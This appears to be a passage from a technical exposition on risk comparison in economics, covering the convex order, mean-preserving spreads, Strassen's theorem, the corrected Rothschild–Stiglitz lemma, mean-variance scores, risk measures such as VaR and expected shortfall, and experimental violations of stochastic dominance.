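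The procedure turns A into B in two rounds. It first moves the probability at 40, two thirds of it to 20 and one third to 80, which gives a payoff of 20, 60 or 80 with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. It then moves the probability at 60, one third of it to 20 and two thirds to 80, which gives B. The two tents peak at 40 and 60, each with a height of 6⅔, and they add up to the flat-topped gap of 10 in the table.

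**From spreads to noise.** Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, credit David Hirshleifer with a simple way to see this step. Moving probability from a middle amount to the two sides is like playing, whenever the middle amount comes up, a fair gamble that sometimes replaces it with one of the outer two. A sequence of spreads is a sequence of fair gambles whose sum has conditional mean 0. The two rounds from A to B produce the coupling with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

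For risks that can take infinitely many values, Rothschild and Stiglitz approximate both distributions by step functions on a fine grid, find the noise for each approximation, and pass to the limit.

The word "spread" can mislead, because a payoff with more spread in the convex order can equal its mean more often. Suppose a payoff is 198 or 202 with equal chances. We replace 198 by a gamble that pays 100 with probability 1/50 and 200 otherwise, and 202 by a gamble that pays 300 with probability 1/50 and 200 otherwise. Both gambles are fair, so the new payoff is riskier in all three senses. Yet it equals its mean, 200, with probability 98%, while the old payoff never does. The 2% chance of paying 100 or 300 outweighs this concentration at the mean.

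### One crossing is enough, but the order allows more

The quickest way to establish the convex order is often to look at where the distribution functions cross. Suppose two risks have equal means, and G is at or above F up to some point and at or below it from there on. Then T first rises and then falls, ending at 0 because the means are equal, so it is never negative. *Variance Contracts* (2020) states a version of this, the Karlin–Novikoff criterion, for the stop-loss functions of losses whose means may differ.

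B's distribution function is above A's between 20 and 40 and below it between 60 and 80, so the criterion applies to A and B. It also applies to any two normal risks with the same mean and different variances, because their distribution functions cross only at the mean, so the convex order ranks every such pair.

A related result by Ohlin (1969) says that if h₁ and h₂ are increasing functions of the same risk with equal expected values, and h₁ crosses h₂ once, from below, then h₂ of the risk is smaller in the convex order than h₁ of it. Suppose a loss L is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and an insurance policy leaves the customer with either half of every loss or the whole loss up to a deductible. With a deductible of about 29.3, the average retained loss is 25 under both policies. Half-and-half sharing leaves the customer with less of a small loss and more of a large one, so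 L/2 crosses min(L, 29.3) once from below. The deductible therefore leaves the customer with a less spread-out loss, at most about 29.3 instead of 50.

The convex order can hold even when the distribution functions cross more than once. Let payoff D be A plus or minus 5, decided by a separate fair coin, so that D is 35, 45, 55 or 65 with equal chances. The added noise is fair, so A ≤cx D. But D's distribution function is above A's from 35 to 40, below it from 40 to 45, above it from 55 to 60 and below it from 60 to 65. T twice rises to 1.25 and returns to 0, and it is never negative.

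A single crossing cannot define the order because, as Chateauneuf and colleagues point out, the relation is not transitive. The distribution functions of a first and second risk may cross once, and those of the second and a third once, while those of the first and third cross several times. Rothschild and Stiglitz made the same observation about combining two spreads, which led them to the integral conditions. For risks on a bounded range, though, repeated single crossings generate the whole order. Y, with distribution G, is riskier than X, with distribution F, exactly when a sequence of distributions starts at F and converges to G, each crossing the previous one once and keeping the same mean.

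### What Strassen's theorem adds

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved their theorem only for risks confined to a bounded interval. They left the extension to the whole line open, as a matter of "delicate convergence problems of little economic interest". The equivalence between agreement and noise was already available without that restriction. Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, had proved that for any two risks with finite means, X ≤cx Y exactly when some coupling X̂, Ŷ satisfies

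E[Ŷ | X̂] = X̂.

Probabilists call such a pair a martingale, meaning that the expected value of Ŷ given X̂ is X̂. The theorem covers normal risks and many others that are not confined to a bounded interval. The martingale coupling plays the same role for the convex order as the coupling with X̂ ≤ Ŷ does for first-order dominance, but it is harder to find. Under first-order dominance, matching the quantiles of the two risks always works. Matching the quantiles of A and B would pair 40 with 20 and 60 with 80, so the expected value of Ŷ given X̂ = 40 would be 20 rather than 40.

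According to Leskelä and Vihola, one direction of Strassen's theorem needs only Jensen's inequality, while his proof of the other uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, a result from functional analysis. That argument shows that a coupling exists without constructing it. For risks with finitely many outcomes, Guéant sets out a direct method. The unknowns are the probabilities πᵢⱼ that X̂ = xᵢ and Ŷ = yⱼ. They must be non-negative, add up to the right probabilities for X and for Y, and satisfy

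Σⱼ πᵢⱼ yⱼ = P(X = xᵢ) · xᵢ for each i.

All the constraints are linear, so a standard linear-programming routine either finds a solution or shows that the convex order does not hold. For A and B, the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 are the only solution.

Strassen's theorem also holds for several amounts at once, such as the losses on two assets. But passing the stop-loss test for every portfolio, meaning every weighted sum of the two losses, no longer guarantees the convex order. Guéant discusses a counterexample by Iosif Pinelis, in which X and Y are random points in a triangle. X is the midpoint of one of the three sides, each with probability 1/3. Y is one of the three corners, each with probability 1/6, or the triangle's centre of gravity with probability 1/2. Every portfolio of X is smaller in the convex order than the same portfolio of Y. But no fair noise turns X into Y, because a fair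 gamble that starts at the midpoint of a side and stays within the triangle can only move along that side, so it never reaches the centre.

The theorem requires finite means because the conditional expectation might otherwise not exist. Côté, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean*, restore it for single amounts by letting the noise be fair given more information than X̂ alone.

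### The mistake in Lemma 1

The original proof of the Rothschild–Stiglitz theorem contains an error at the step from the integral conditions to spreads. Rothschild and Stiglitz's Lemma 1 concerns risks with finitely many outcomes and uses a different kind of spread from the one above. Their spread involves four amounts, and it moves some probability from the second down to the first and some from the third up to the fourth, keeping the mean the same. One such step turns A into B, moving probability ½ from 40 to 20 and probability ½ from 60 to 80.

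To prove the lemma, Rothschild and Stiglitz take the first block above zero and the first block below zero in the graph of G − F. They trim the larger block until the two areas match and treat the matched pair as a spread. Removing this pair leaves a simpler difference, and they repeat the step until nothing remains.

Rasmusen and Petrakis found that the proof assumes a gap between the two blocks. The integral conditions only ensure that the positive block ends no later than the negative one begins, so the blocks may touch. They touch when a certain payment of 50 becomes a payoff of 40 or 60 with equal chances, because G − F is then ½ from 40 to 50 and −½ from 50 to 60. A four-point spread must take probability from two amounts, but the certain payment has probability at only one, so no four-point spread can be applied to it. Rasmusen and Petrakis therefore proposed the three-point spread,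 which takes probability from a single amount.

Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, reported an error in the construction of the spread, modified the spread, and concluded that all the original results still held. Rasmusen (2019), in *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"*, explains that this was a different flaw, in which the construction can produce something that is not a distribution function. A pair of payoffs from Leshno and colleagues, multiplied here by 100, illustrates the flaw. Payoff Q is 30, 50 or 80 with probability 0.1 each, and otherwise 100. Payoff P is 10, 60 or 90 with probability 0.1 each, and otherwise 100. Both have mean 86, and P is riskier.

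The first positive block runs from 10 to 30 and the first negative block from 50 to 60, both with height 0.1. Trimming the positive block to the negative block's width cuts it off at 20. The resulting "spread" takes probability 0.1 away from 20, where Q has none, and leaves a probability of −0.1 there.

For this pair, two four-point spreads fix the flaw by reducing the block's height instead of its width. The first moves probability 0.05 from 30 to 10 and 0.1 from 50 to 60. The second moves 0.05 from 30 to 10 and 0.1 from 80 to 90. No such adjustment works for the certain payment of 50.

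Both corrections claimed too much for the four-point version. Rasmusen and Petrakis argued that the two kinds of spread are equivalent because any three-point change is the sum of two four-point changes. The arithmetic is right, but the intermediate stage may need negative probabilities. In the example of the certain 50, their construction could begin by taking probability ½ from 45, where there is none. They noticed this difficulty but mentioned it only as a point in favour of their own definition. Abe, Deb and Seo (2011) settled the matter in *Rothschild and Stiglitz's mean preserving*, showing that Lemma 1 is false in general with four-point spreads and true with three-point ones.

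The correction took a long time to reach readers. Rothschild agreed in a letter to Rasmusen that there was "a glitch in our proof". The *Journal of Economic Theory*, which had published the original article, rejected the note by Rasmusen and Petrakis. The note appeared in a conference volume in 1992. Rasmusen and Petrakis tried again after the journal published the comment by Leshno and colleagues. Rasmusen (2000) records in *Rasmusen's Mean-Preserving-Spread Story Page* that the editor replied in 2000 that "the point is correct" but did not publish it.

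Abe's procedure gives a complete proof of the corrected lemma, and it never uses an amount that neither payoff can take. From Q to P it needs four steps:

| Amount | Q | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.0875 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
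| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Abe also describes an earlier solution by Machina and John Pratt (1997), who use a more general kind of spread that covers the three-point and four-point versions and also applies to continuous distributions.

The theorem still holds. It states that noise, agreement and the integral conditions are equivalent, and none of these is defined using three- or four-point spreads. Rothschild and Stiglitz needed Lemma 1 only to get from the integral conditions to noise, and three-point spreads are enough for that step. Strassen's theorem gives the same result without any spreads, because the integral conditions are equivalent to the convex order, which guarantees a fair coupling.

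## What a comparison of variances shows

If two risks X and Y share the mean m and X ≤cx Y, then Var(X) ≤ Var(Y), because the variance is the expected value of the convex function (x − m)². The converse is false, which is easier to see when the variance is written in terms of the stop-loss function Ψ(w), the expected amount by which a risk exceeds the threshold w.

### Variance as an area

For any amount x,

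(x − m)² = 2 ∫ max(x − w, 0) dw + 2 ∫ max(w − x, 0) dw,

where the first integral runs over thresholds above m and the second over thresholds below m. If x is above m, the second integral is 0 and the first is the area of a right-angled triangle with two sides of length x − m. If x is below m, the roles are reversed.

Now take expected values. The average of max(X − w, 0) is Ψ_X(w), and the average of max(w − X, 0) is Ψ_X(w) + w − m. The term w − m is the same for every risk with mean m, so it cancels when we subtract one variance from another. For risks with equal means and finite variances, this leaves

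Var(Y) − Var(X) = 2 ∫ (Ψ_Y(w) − Ψ_X(w)) dw,

with w running over all thresholds. Su and colleagues derive a general version for higher moments.

For A (40 or 60) and B (20 or 80), the gap between the stop-loss functions rises linearly from 0 at 20 to 10 at 40, stays at 10 until 60, and falls linearly to 0 at 80. The area under this gap is 100 + 200 + 100 = 400. Twice that area is 800, which equals the difference between B's variance of 900 and A's variance of 100.

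The variance gives every threshold the same weight, but other convex functions do not. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) recalls that every convex function is a mixture of threshold functions plus a straight line. If φ is smooth, the weight on the threshold w is the second derivative φ″(w), so that for equal means

E[φ(Y)] − E[φ(X)] = ∫ φ″(w) (Ψ_Y(w) − Ψ_X(w)) dw.

For (x − m)² the weight is 2 at every threshold, so a negative gap at some thresholds can be offset in the total by large enough positive gaps at others. The convex order requires the gap to be nonnegative at every threshold.

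So if the convex order ranks two risks with equal variances, the risks have the same distribution. The gap is continuous and never negative, and the area under it is zero, so it is zero everywhere. Denuit and colleagues apply this to their example in which competition has made two shops' average waits equal. Competition can then be expected to equalise the variances too, and once it does, neither order can rank the shops unless their waits have the same distribution.

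The result for the square also holds for any strictly convex or strictly concave function with a continuous second derivative, by a theorem of Cheung (2010) that Yin (2015) cites in *Remarks on equality of two distributions under some partial orders*. For example, if someone with utility √x is indifferent between two positive payoffs with equal means but different distributions, the convex order cannot rank the payoffs.

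The convex order also gives upper limits on the variance. Denuit and colleagues show that, among risks with mean m and values between a and b, the most spread-out one takes only the values a and b. Its variance, (m − a)(b − m), is therefore the largest in the class. For amounts between 20 and 80 with mean 50, this risk is B, so the limit is 900. If the density must also have a single peak at 50, the most spread-out risk is uniform from 20 to 80, and the limit drops to 300.

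### A lower variance without agreement

Payoffs L and M have the same mean, and L has less than half the variance of M:

| Payoff | Amounts | Mean | Variance | E[√x] | E[min(x, 10)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 with probability 0.1, otherwise 10 | 9 | 9 | 2.85 | 9 |
| M | 8 with probability 0.95, otherwise 28 | 9 | 19 | 2.95 | 8.1 |

Both utility functions in the table are concave, but a person with utility √x prefers M and a person with utility min(x, 10) prefers L. Most of M's variance comes from a 5% chance of a large gain, while most of L's comes from a 10% chance of getting nothing.

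The gap Ψ_M − Ψ_L falls from 0 at w = 0 to −0.8 at w = 8, rises to 0.9 at w = 10, and returns to 0 at w = 28. The negative part has an area of about 3.6 and the positive part about 8.6. The net area is 5, which is half the difference between the variances.

The two people weight these thresholds differently. The curvature of √x is greatest near 0, so the person with this utility gives the most weight to low thresholds, where the gap is negative. The function min(x, 10) bends only at 10, so for the other person only the gap at 10 matters. That gap is 0.9, which is the difference between 9 and 8.1.

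Rothschild and Stiglitz state that every concave utility function that is not quadratic ranks some risks with equal means differently from the variance. The formula with weights shows why. If a utility function curves more sharply near one threshold than near another, there are two risks whose gap is negative near the first threshold and positive near the second, with a positive total area.

### When variance is enough

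For the quadratic utility function u(x) = x − bx², with b > 0, the expected utility of a risk with mean m is

E[u(X)] = m − b(m² + Var(X)).

When the means are equal, a person with this quadratic utility always prefers the lower variance. But the function peaks at x = 1/(2b) and then falls. With b = 0.01, the peak is at 50, and a payment of 100 has the same utility as a payment of 0. Quadratic utility therefore describes someone who prefers more to less only if no payoff exceeds the peak.

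The other approach is to restrict the distributions instead of the utility function. Suppose X is a shrunken copy of Y around the shared mean, so that X has the distribution of m + s(Y − m) for some s between 0 and 1. This equals sY + (1 − s)m, and convexity gives

E[φ(X)] ≤ s E[φ(Y)] + (1 − s) φ(m).

Jensen's inequality gives φ(m) ≤ E[φ(Y)], so the right-hand side is at most E[φ(Y)], and therefore X ≤cx Y. So when the distributions in a family differ only by shifting and rescaling, as normal distributions do, the variance ranks risks with equal means exactly as the convex order does. A and B are such a pair, because A is B shrunk to a third of its width around 50.

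The economist James Tobin had conjectured that mean–variance analysis would be sound for a restricted class of distributions, and had complained that its critics "owe us more than demonstrations that it rests on restrictive assumptions". Rothschild and Stiglitz replied that his proof covered only distributions that differ by shifting and rescaling. They thought the idea of a "two-parameter family" had caused needless confusion. Any rule that assigns a distribution to each pair of numbers defines such a family, so belonging to one does not make the variance a reliable guide to risk.

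Their counterexample uses a family of payoffs whose distribution functions each consist of two straight pieces. One piece has slope a and reaches ¼ at the amount 1, and the other has slope c and reaches ¾ at the amount 3. With a = c = ¼, the payoff is uniform from 0 to 4. With a = ½ and c = 1/6, half the probability is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and the other half evenly from 1.5 to 4.5. Both payoffs have mean 2, and their variances are about 1.33 and 1.42. But the payoff with the higher variance never falls below 0.5, so someone who badly needs 0.5 will prefer it.

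Comparing variances also settles the convex order in some families beyond those made by shifting and rescaling one distribution. Sayit (2024), in *A discussion of stochastic dominance and mean-risk optimal portfolio problems*, considers returns of the form a + bZ + c√Z·N, where N is standard normal and Z is positive and independent of N. Such distributions often fit financial returns better than normal ones. Given Z, the return is normal with mean a + bZ and variance c²Z. If two returns share a, b and the distribution of Z, the one with the smaller c is less spread out for each value of Z, and averaging over Z preserves the ranking.

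Sayit's Lemma 2.10 states that even when the values of b differ, one return second-order dominates another exactly when its mean is at least as high and its c is no larger. A comparison of variances shows that this is false. Let Z be uniform between 1 and 3, and compare 10(Z − 2) + √Z·N with 1.1√Z·N. Both have mean 0, and the first has the smaller c, so the lemma implies that every risk-averse person would find it at least as good as the second. But its variance is about 35.3, against 2.42 for the second. When means are equal, second-order dominance is the same as the convex order, so the dominating return cannot have the higher variance. Sayit's theorem about optimal portfolios relies on the lemma, so its proof works only when b is the same for all the portfolios compared, as it is when returns are symmetric.

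### Scores that combine the mean with a penalty

Since Harry Markowitz's work on portfolios in 1952, investors have also used the variance to compare payoffs with different means. One way is to choose the payoff with the highest score E[X] − k·Var(X), where k > 0. This rule can reject a payoff that first-order dominates the one chosen.

Scoring a gamble by its mean minus k times its variance can rank a sure 0 above an even chance of 0 or 100, although the gamble can never do worse than the sure 0. The gamble has a mean of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so its score is 50 − 2,500k. For any k above 0.02 this is negative, and the sure 0 ranks higher. A smaller positive k has the same problem at larger stakes, since an even chance of 0 or h has a negative score once h exceeds 2/k.

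Replacing the variance with the standard deviation, its square root, does not fix this. If the score is the mean minus half the standard deviation, a 10% chance of 100 scores 10 − 15 = −5 and again ranks below a sure 0. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) reports the same failure for losses, with any positive multiple of the variance or the standard deviation.

A payoff always dominates its own worst outcome, so a score that respects dominance cannot subtract a penalty larger than the distance from the mean to that outcome. For a 10% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, this distance is 10 but the standard deviation is 30, so the full standard deviation is too large a penalty. In the class of scores covered by *Optimal insurance with mean-deviation measures* (2023), each extra unit of deviation may also add at most one unit to the penalty. A penalty with a squared term can meet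 this condition only while deviations stay small.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, avoid the conflict by penalising only shortfalls below the mean. The absolute semideviation of a payoff is

d(X) = E[max(E[X] − X, 0)],

which is half the average distance from the mean. They prove that the score E[X] − λd(X) never ranks a payoff below one that it dominates, in either the first-order or the second-order sense, as long as λ is between 0 and 1.

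Suppose Y dominates X. Then Y's expected shortfall below any fixed threshold, including E[X], is at most X's. Raising the threshold from E[X] to E[Y] adds at most E[Y] − E[X] to Y's expected shortfall. So d(Y) ≤ d(X) + E[Y] − E[X], which rearranges to E[Y] − d(Y) ≥ E[X] − d(X). This is the claim for λ = 1, and combining it with E[Y] ≥ E[X] gives the claim for smaller λ.

For the even chance of 0 or 100, the semideviation d is 25, so the score is at least 25 when λ is at most 1, which is higher than the score of the sure 0. The limit of 1 on λ is necessary. A 5% chance of 100 has mean 5 and semideviation 4.75, so with λ = 1.1 its score is about −0.2, which is lower than the score of the sure 0.

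The same result holds for the standard semideviation, the square root of the expected squared shortfall below the mean. For symmetric payoffs, the full standard deviation is also safe, again with a weight of at most 1. Markowitz recommended a one-sided version of the variance in 1959.

These scores never contradict dominance, but they still rank risks on which people disagree. The absolute semideviation is 0.9 for L and 0.95 for M, which favours L, but the standard semideviation is about 2.85 for L and 0.97 for M, which favours M.

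### Background risk can make variance enough

As an earlier section described, Pomatto and colleagues prove that if a payoff X has a higher mean than a payoff Y, then some independent risk Z makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z. They also prove that if X and Y have equal means and finite variances, and X has the lower variance, then some independent Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends these results to higher orders of dominance, for risks ranked by their moments.

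The reasoning is the same as for means, but uses the gap between stop-loss functions instead of the gap between distribution functions. If Z is spread widely enough, the averaged gap has the same sign as the gap's total area, which is half the difference between the variances. For L and M that area is 5, so a suitable Z makes L + Z dominate M + Z.

**How the noise is built.** To correct the negative averages that normal noise W leaves far from the centre, Pomatto and colleagues set

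Z = W + U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N.

The U's are independent draws from one distribution, which puts its probability where normal noise alone leaves an error. Adding one draw offsets the negative values but introduces a smaller error, which a second draw offsets, and so on. The number of draws N equals n with probability (1 − c)cⁿ, which adds up all the corrections in the right proportions. Widening W can make c arbitrarily small, so Z can be almost indistinguishable from normal noise.

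For the means theorem, Pomatto and colleagues also construct a single Z that works for many pairs at once. If all amounts lie between −M and M and the means differ by at least εM, Z needs a standard deviation of at most 30M/ε. For gambles between −$10 and $10 whose means differ by at least $1, this is $3,000.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, find that much smaller background risks are enough if their lower tail is heavier. They measure the riskiness of a gamble X by the number R that solves E[exp(−X/R)] = 1, and background risk by its "exponential size" S, the largest number for which the density g satisfies g′/g ≤ 1/S everywhere. A large S means the density falls slowly towards big losses. If a gamble has a positive mean and R ≤ S, accepting it first-order dominates refusing it. The condition R ≤ S cannot be weakened and still cover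 every gamble with that riskiness.

An even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 has a riskiness of about $110. The table gives standard deviations of background risk that are sufficient for three such gambles. The tails of the Laplace and logistic distributions shrink exponentially, but normal tails shrink too fast for the theorem, so the last column assumes that mean wealth is $100,000 and that wealth cannot fall below zero.

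| Even chance of | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, wealth never below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$11 or −$10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| +$110 or −$100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| +$1,100 or −$1,000 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Risks of the necessary size are therefore common, although the exact shape of their tails also matters.

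The heavy tail also limits what the theorems show about very cautious people. Someone with utility −e^(−x) prefers M to L, because the expected value of e^(−x) is about 0.0003 for M and 0.1 for L. Adding an independent Z multiplies both numbers by E[e^(−Z)], so the preference stays the same if that factor is finite. Any Z that makes L + Z dominate M + Z must therefore make the factor infinite. Both expected utilities are then minus infinity, so they can't determine which payoff this person should choose. The agreement covers only people whose expected utilities remain finite.

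Pomatto and colleagues use their variance theorem to characterise the score E[X] − k·Var(X). Let C(X) be a person's certainty equivalent of X, for payoffs whose moments are all finite. If a mean-preserving spread never raises C, and C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y) whenever X and Y are independent, then C(X) = E[X] − k·Var(X) for some k ≥ 0.

Suppose X and Y have equal means and X has the lower variance. Choose a Z that makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. Then C(X) + C(Z) ≥ C(Y) + C(Z), so C(X) ≥ C(Y). C therefore ranks payoffs with equal means by variance. Since the variances of independent payoffs add, the penalty must be proportional to the variance.

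If C must instead respect first-order dominance, the same cancellation works with the means theorem and leaves only C(X) = E[X]. A C that is additive over independent payoffs therefore cannot both respect first-order dominance and penalize variance. With any positive penalty for variance, C will, at some stakes, rank a sure 0 above an even chance of 0 or a gain.

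## Which decision-makers follow the two orders, and what they then choose

Under expected utility, everyone who prefers more to less follows first-order dominance, and no one with a concave utility function prefers the payoff that the convex order ranks as more spread out. Under other models of choice, the conditions for following the orders are different. Even someone who follows both orders may react unexpectedly when a risk changes, because the orders rank given risks and do not determine how much of a risk a person will take on.

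### Preferring the mean and disliking every spread

A person is weakly risk-averse if, for every risk, they like getting its mean for certain at least as much as taking the risk. A person is strongly risk-averse if they like X at least as much as Y whenever X ≤cx Y. Strong risk aversion implies weak risk aversion, because the certain mean lies below the risk in the convex order.

Under expected utility the converse holds too. Take a payoff of a with probability p and b otherwise. A weakly risk-averse person prefers its mean, so

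u(pa + (1 − p)b) ≥ pu(a) + (1 − p)u(b).

This holds for all a, b and p, so u is concave, and a person with concave utility dislikes every mean-preserving spread.

The argument needs utilities weighted by plain probabilities. In rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed in the 1980s, the weight of an outcome also depends on its rank among the other outcomes. For a payoff with possible amounts x₁ < x₂ < … < xₖ, the person maximises

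V(X) = u(x₁) + f(P(X > x₁))(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + f(P(X > x₂))(u(x₃) − u(x₂)) + …

Here f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The person is sure of at least u(x₁), and each further increase in utility is multiplied by f(p), where p is the probability of getting more than the previous amount. If f(p) = p, this is expected utility. For any such f, raising the probability of exceeding a threshold cannot lower V, so everyone with rank-dependent utility follows first-order dominance.

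Following the convex order requires more of a decision-maker. Chateauneuf and colleagues report that a person with concave utility is weakly risk-averse exactly when f(p) ≤ p for every p, and strongly risk-averse exactly when f is convex. If f is convex and runs from 0 to 1, f(p) never exceeds p, so strong risk aversion implies weak risk aversion.

Suppose a person has u(x) = x and an f that takes the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 at the probabilities ¼, ½ and ¾, with straight lines in between. This f is never above p, but it is not convex. Payoff A (40 or 60) is worth 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 46 to this person. Payoff D, which is A plus or minus 5, decided by a separate fair coin, is worth 35 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 47. The person prefers a certain 50 to either payoff, but also prefers D to A, although D is A with fair noise added.

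This happens because the weights on D's outcomes, from 35 up to 65, are 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Where A pays 40, the extra 5 gets more weight than the lost 5 (0.4 against 0.3), and the same is true where A pays 60 (0.2 against 0.1). If f is convex, a better outcome never gets more weight than an equally likely worse one, so adding fair noise never helps.

Weakly risk-averse people do agree about a narrower kind of spread. Y is a monotone increase in risk over X if the two have the same mean and the difference between their quantiles, G⁻¹(p) − F⁻¹(p), never falls as p rises. The noise that turns X into Y then rises and falls with X, so it never offsets X. B (20 or 80) is a monotone increase in risk over A because the lower half of outcomes falls by 20 and the upper half rises by 20. D is not, because its four quarters change by −5, 5, −5 and 5, so the difference falls between the second and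 third quarters.

A person with concave utility dislikes every monotone increase in risk exactly when f(p) ≤ p. The person in the example values B at 38, well below A. The condition on quantiles cannot be weakened, because if Y has the same mean as X but is not a monotone increase in risk over it, some person with linear utility and f(p) ≤ p strictly prefers Y.

A condition between the two matters for insurance. Suppose a loss occurs with probability 1 − p. A person with rank-dependent and linear utility will pay up to 1 − f(p) for each unit of cover, when the fair price is 1 − p. Risk-averse people with expected utility always accept a proportionally higher mark-up for rarer losses, but this person does so only if the ratio (1 − f(p))/(1 − p) rises with p. For a given premium, a deductible is always this person's best form of insurance exactly when that ratio rises with p and f(p) ≤ p. In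 the example the ratio falls from 1.4 at p = ½ to 1.2 at p = ¾, so a deductible need not be the best policy.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often rank losses by a single number instead of a utility function. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation*, define the two most popular regulatory measures for a loss with distribution function F:

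VaRₚ = F⁻¹(p) and ESₚ = (1/(1 − p)) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from p to 1.

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the loss. Expected shortfall (ES) at the 95% level is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes.

| Loss | Mean | VaR at 95% | ES at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: 100 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| J: 150 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 15 | 150 | 150 |
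| K: 1,000 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 | 200 |

J first-order dominates H, so J is the larger loss and both measures are higher for it. Neither measure can be lower for a dominating loss, because its quantiles are at least as high at every level and both measures are built from quantiles. According to Chen and colleagues, almost all risk measures in practical use respect first-order dominance.

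K is a mean-preserving spread of H because it replaces each loss of 100 with a fair gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing. At the 95% level, expected shortfall doubles, but value at risk drops to 0 because K's loss of 1,000 has a probability of only 1%, which is less than 5%.

Expected shortfall always respects the convex order. If X ≤cx Y, the two have equal means, and for any given share of the lowest outcomes, the average is at least as high for X as for Y. The average of the remaining, higher outcomes is therefore at most as high for X as for Y.

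Expected shortfall and value at risk both fit the rank-dependent formula with linear utility, if payoffs are losses with a minus sign. For expected shortfall at 95%, f is 0 up to 0.95 and then rises in a straight line to 1, so it is convex. For value at risk at 95%, f jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.95, so it lies above p between 0.95 and 1. A manager who minimises value at risk is therefore not even weakly risk-averse. Such a manager prefers K, which has a value at risk of 0, to a certain loss of 10, K's mean, which has a value at risk of 10.

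### Do people obey the orders?

Both expected utility and rank-dependent utility imply that people follow first-order dominance. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman argue that people do so when the dominance is easy to see, and often fail to when it is not. They gave 150 people two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
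- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

In the first choice 84% took the sure gain, and in the second 87% took the gamble. Respondents knew they faced both decisions together, and 73% chose the sure gain and the gamble, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better either way. When respondents saw the two combinations written out, they always chose the better one.

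The second choice also tests attitudes to spread. The gamble has the same mean as the sure loss, −$750, so it is a mean-preserving spread of it. The 87% of respondents who preferred the gamble were not even weakly risk-averse. Tversky and Kahneman explain this with a value function that measures gains and losses from a reference point, and is concave for gains and convex for losses. However, they add that people usually avoid the gamble when the probability of losing is small.

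There is less evidence on the convex order than on first-order dominance. A choice between a gamble and its mean tests only weak risk aversion, while a test of strong risk aversion needs two uncertain payoffs with the same mean. Bruner (2008), in *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, knew of experiments in which people had violated second-order dominance, but of none showing that risk-averse people satisfy it.

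The psychologist Michael Birnbaum devised a single choice that can lead people to violate first-order dominance. The two options are variations on a lottery that pays £96 with probability 90% and £12 otherwise. The improved version pays £96 with probability 90%, £14 with probability 5% and £12 with probability 5%. The worsened version pays £96 with probability 85%, £90 with probability 5% and £12 with probability 10%. The improved version dominates the original, which dominates the worsened version, yet Birnbaum (2006) found that over 70% of participants preferred the worsened version to the improved one.

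Birnbaum later joined researchers who expected that training would largely remove the effect. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, recruited 1,309 people online and analysed 1,072 of them after exclusions that they had registered in advance. The participants saw the lotteries as sets of 20 tickets:

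| | Worse lottery | Better lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 17 tickets at £96, 1 at £90, 2 at £12 | 18 tickets at £96, 1 at £14, 1 at £12 |
| Split | 17 at £96, then 90, 12, 12 | 17 at £96, then 96, 14, 12 |

With the merged display, 68% chose the worse lottery, and 71% did so for a similar pair with 25 tickets. With the split display, 18% did. The split display is a coupling, since it pairs each ticket in the worse lottery with a ticket in the better one that pays at least as much.

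In training, people switched between the two displays at least six times and compared the lotteries ticket by ticket. Of the 687 people trained, 24.2% moved from the worse lottery to the better one, but 13.4% moved the other way. The net improvement was 11 percentage points, which left a majority choosing the worse lottery. Carelessness cannot be the main explanation. Each participant had only a small chance of being paid, and so had little reason to think hard, but people with the same incentives rarely chose the worse lottery when they saw the split display.

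Education makes some difference. In Birnbaum's earlier work, about 70% of high school graduates violated dominance, compared with 50% of people with doctorates and 42% of those with doctorates who had also read about decision making.

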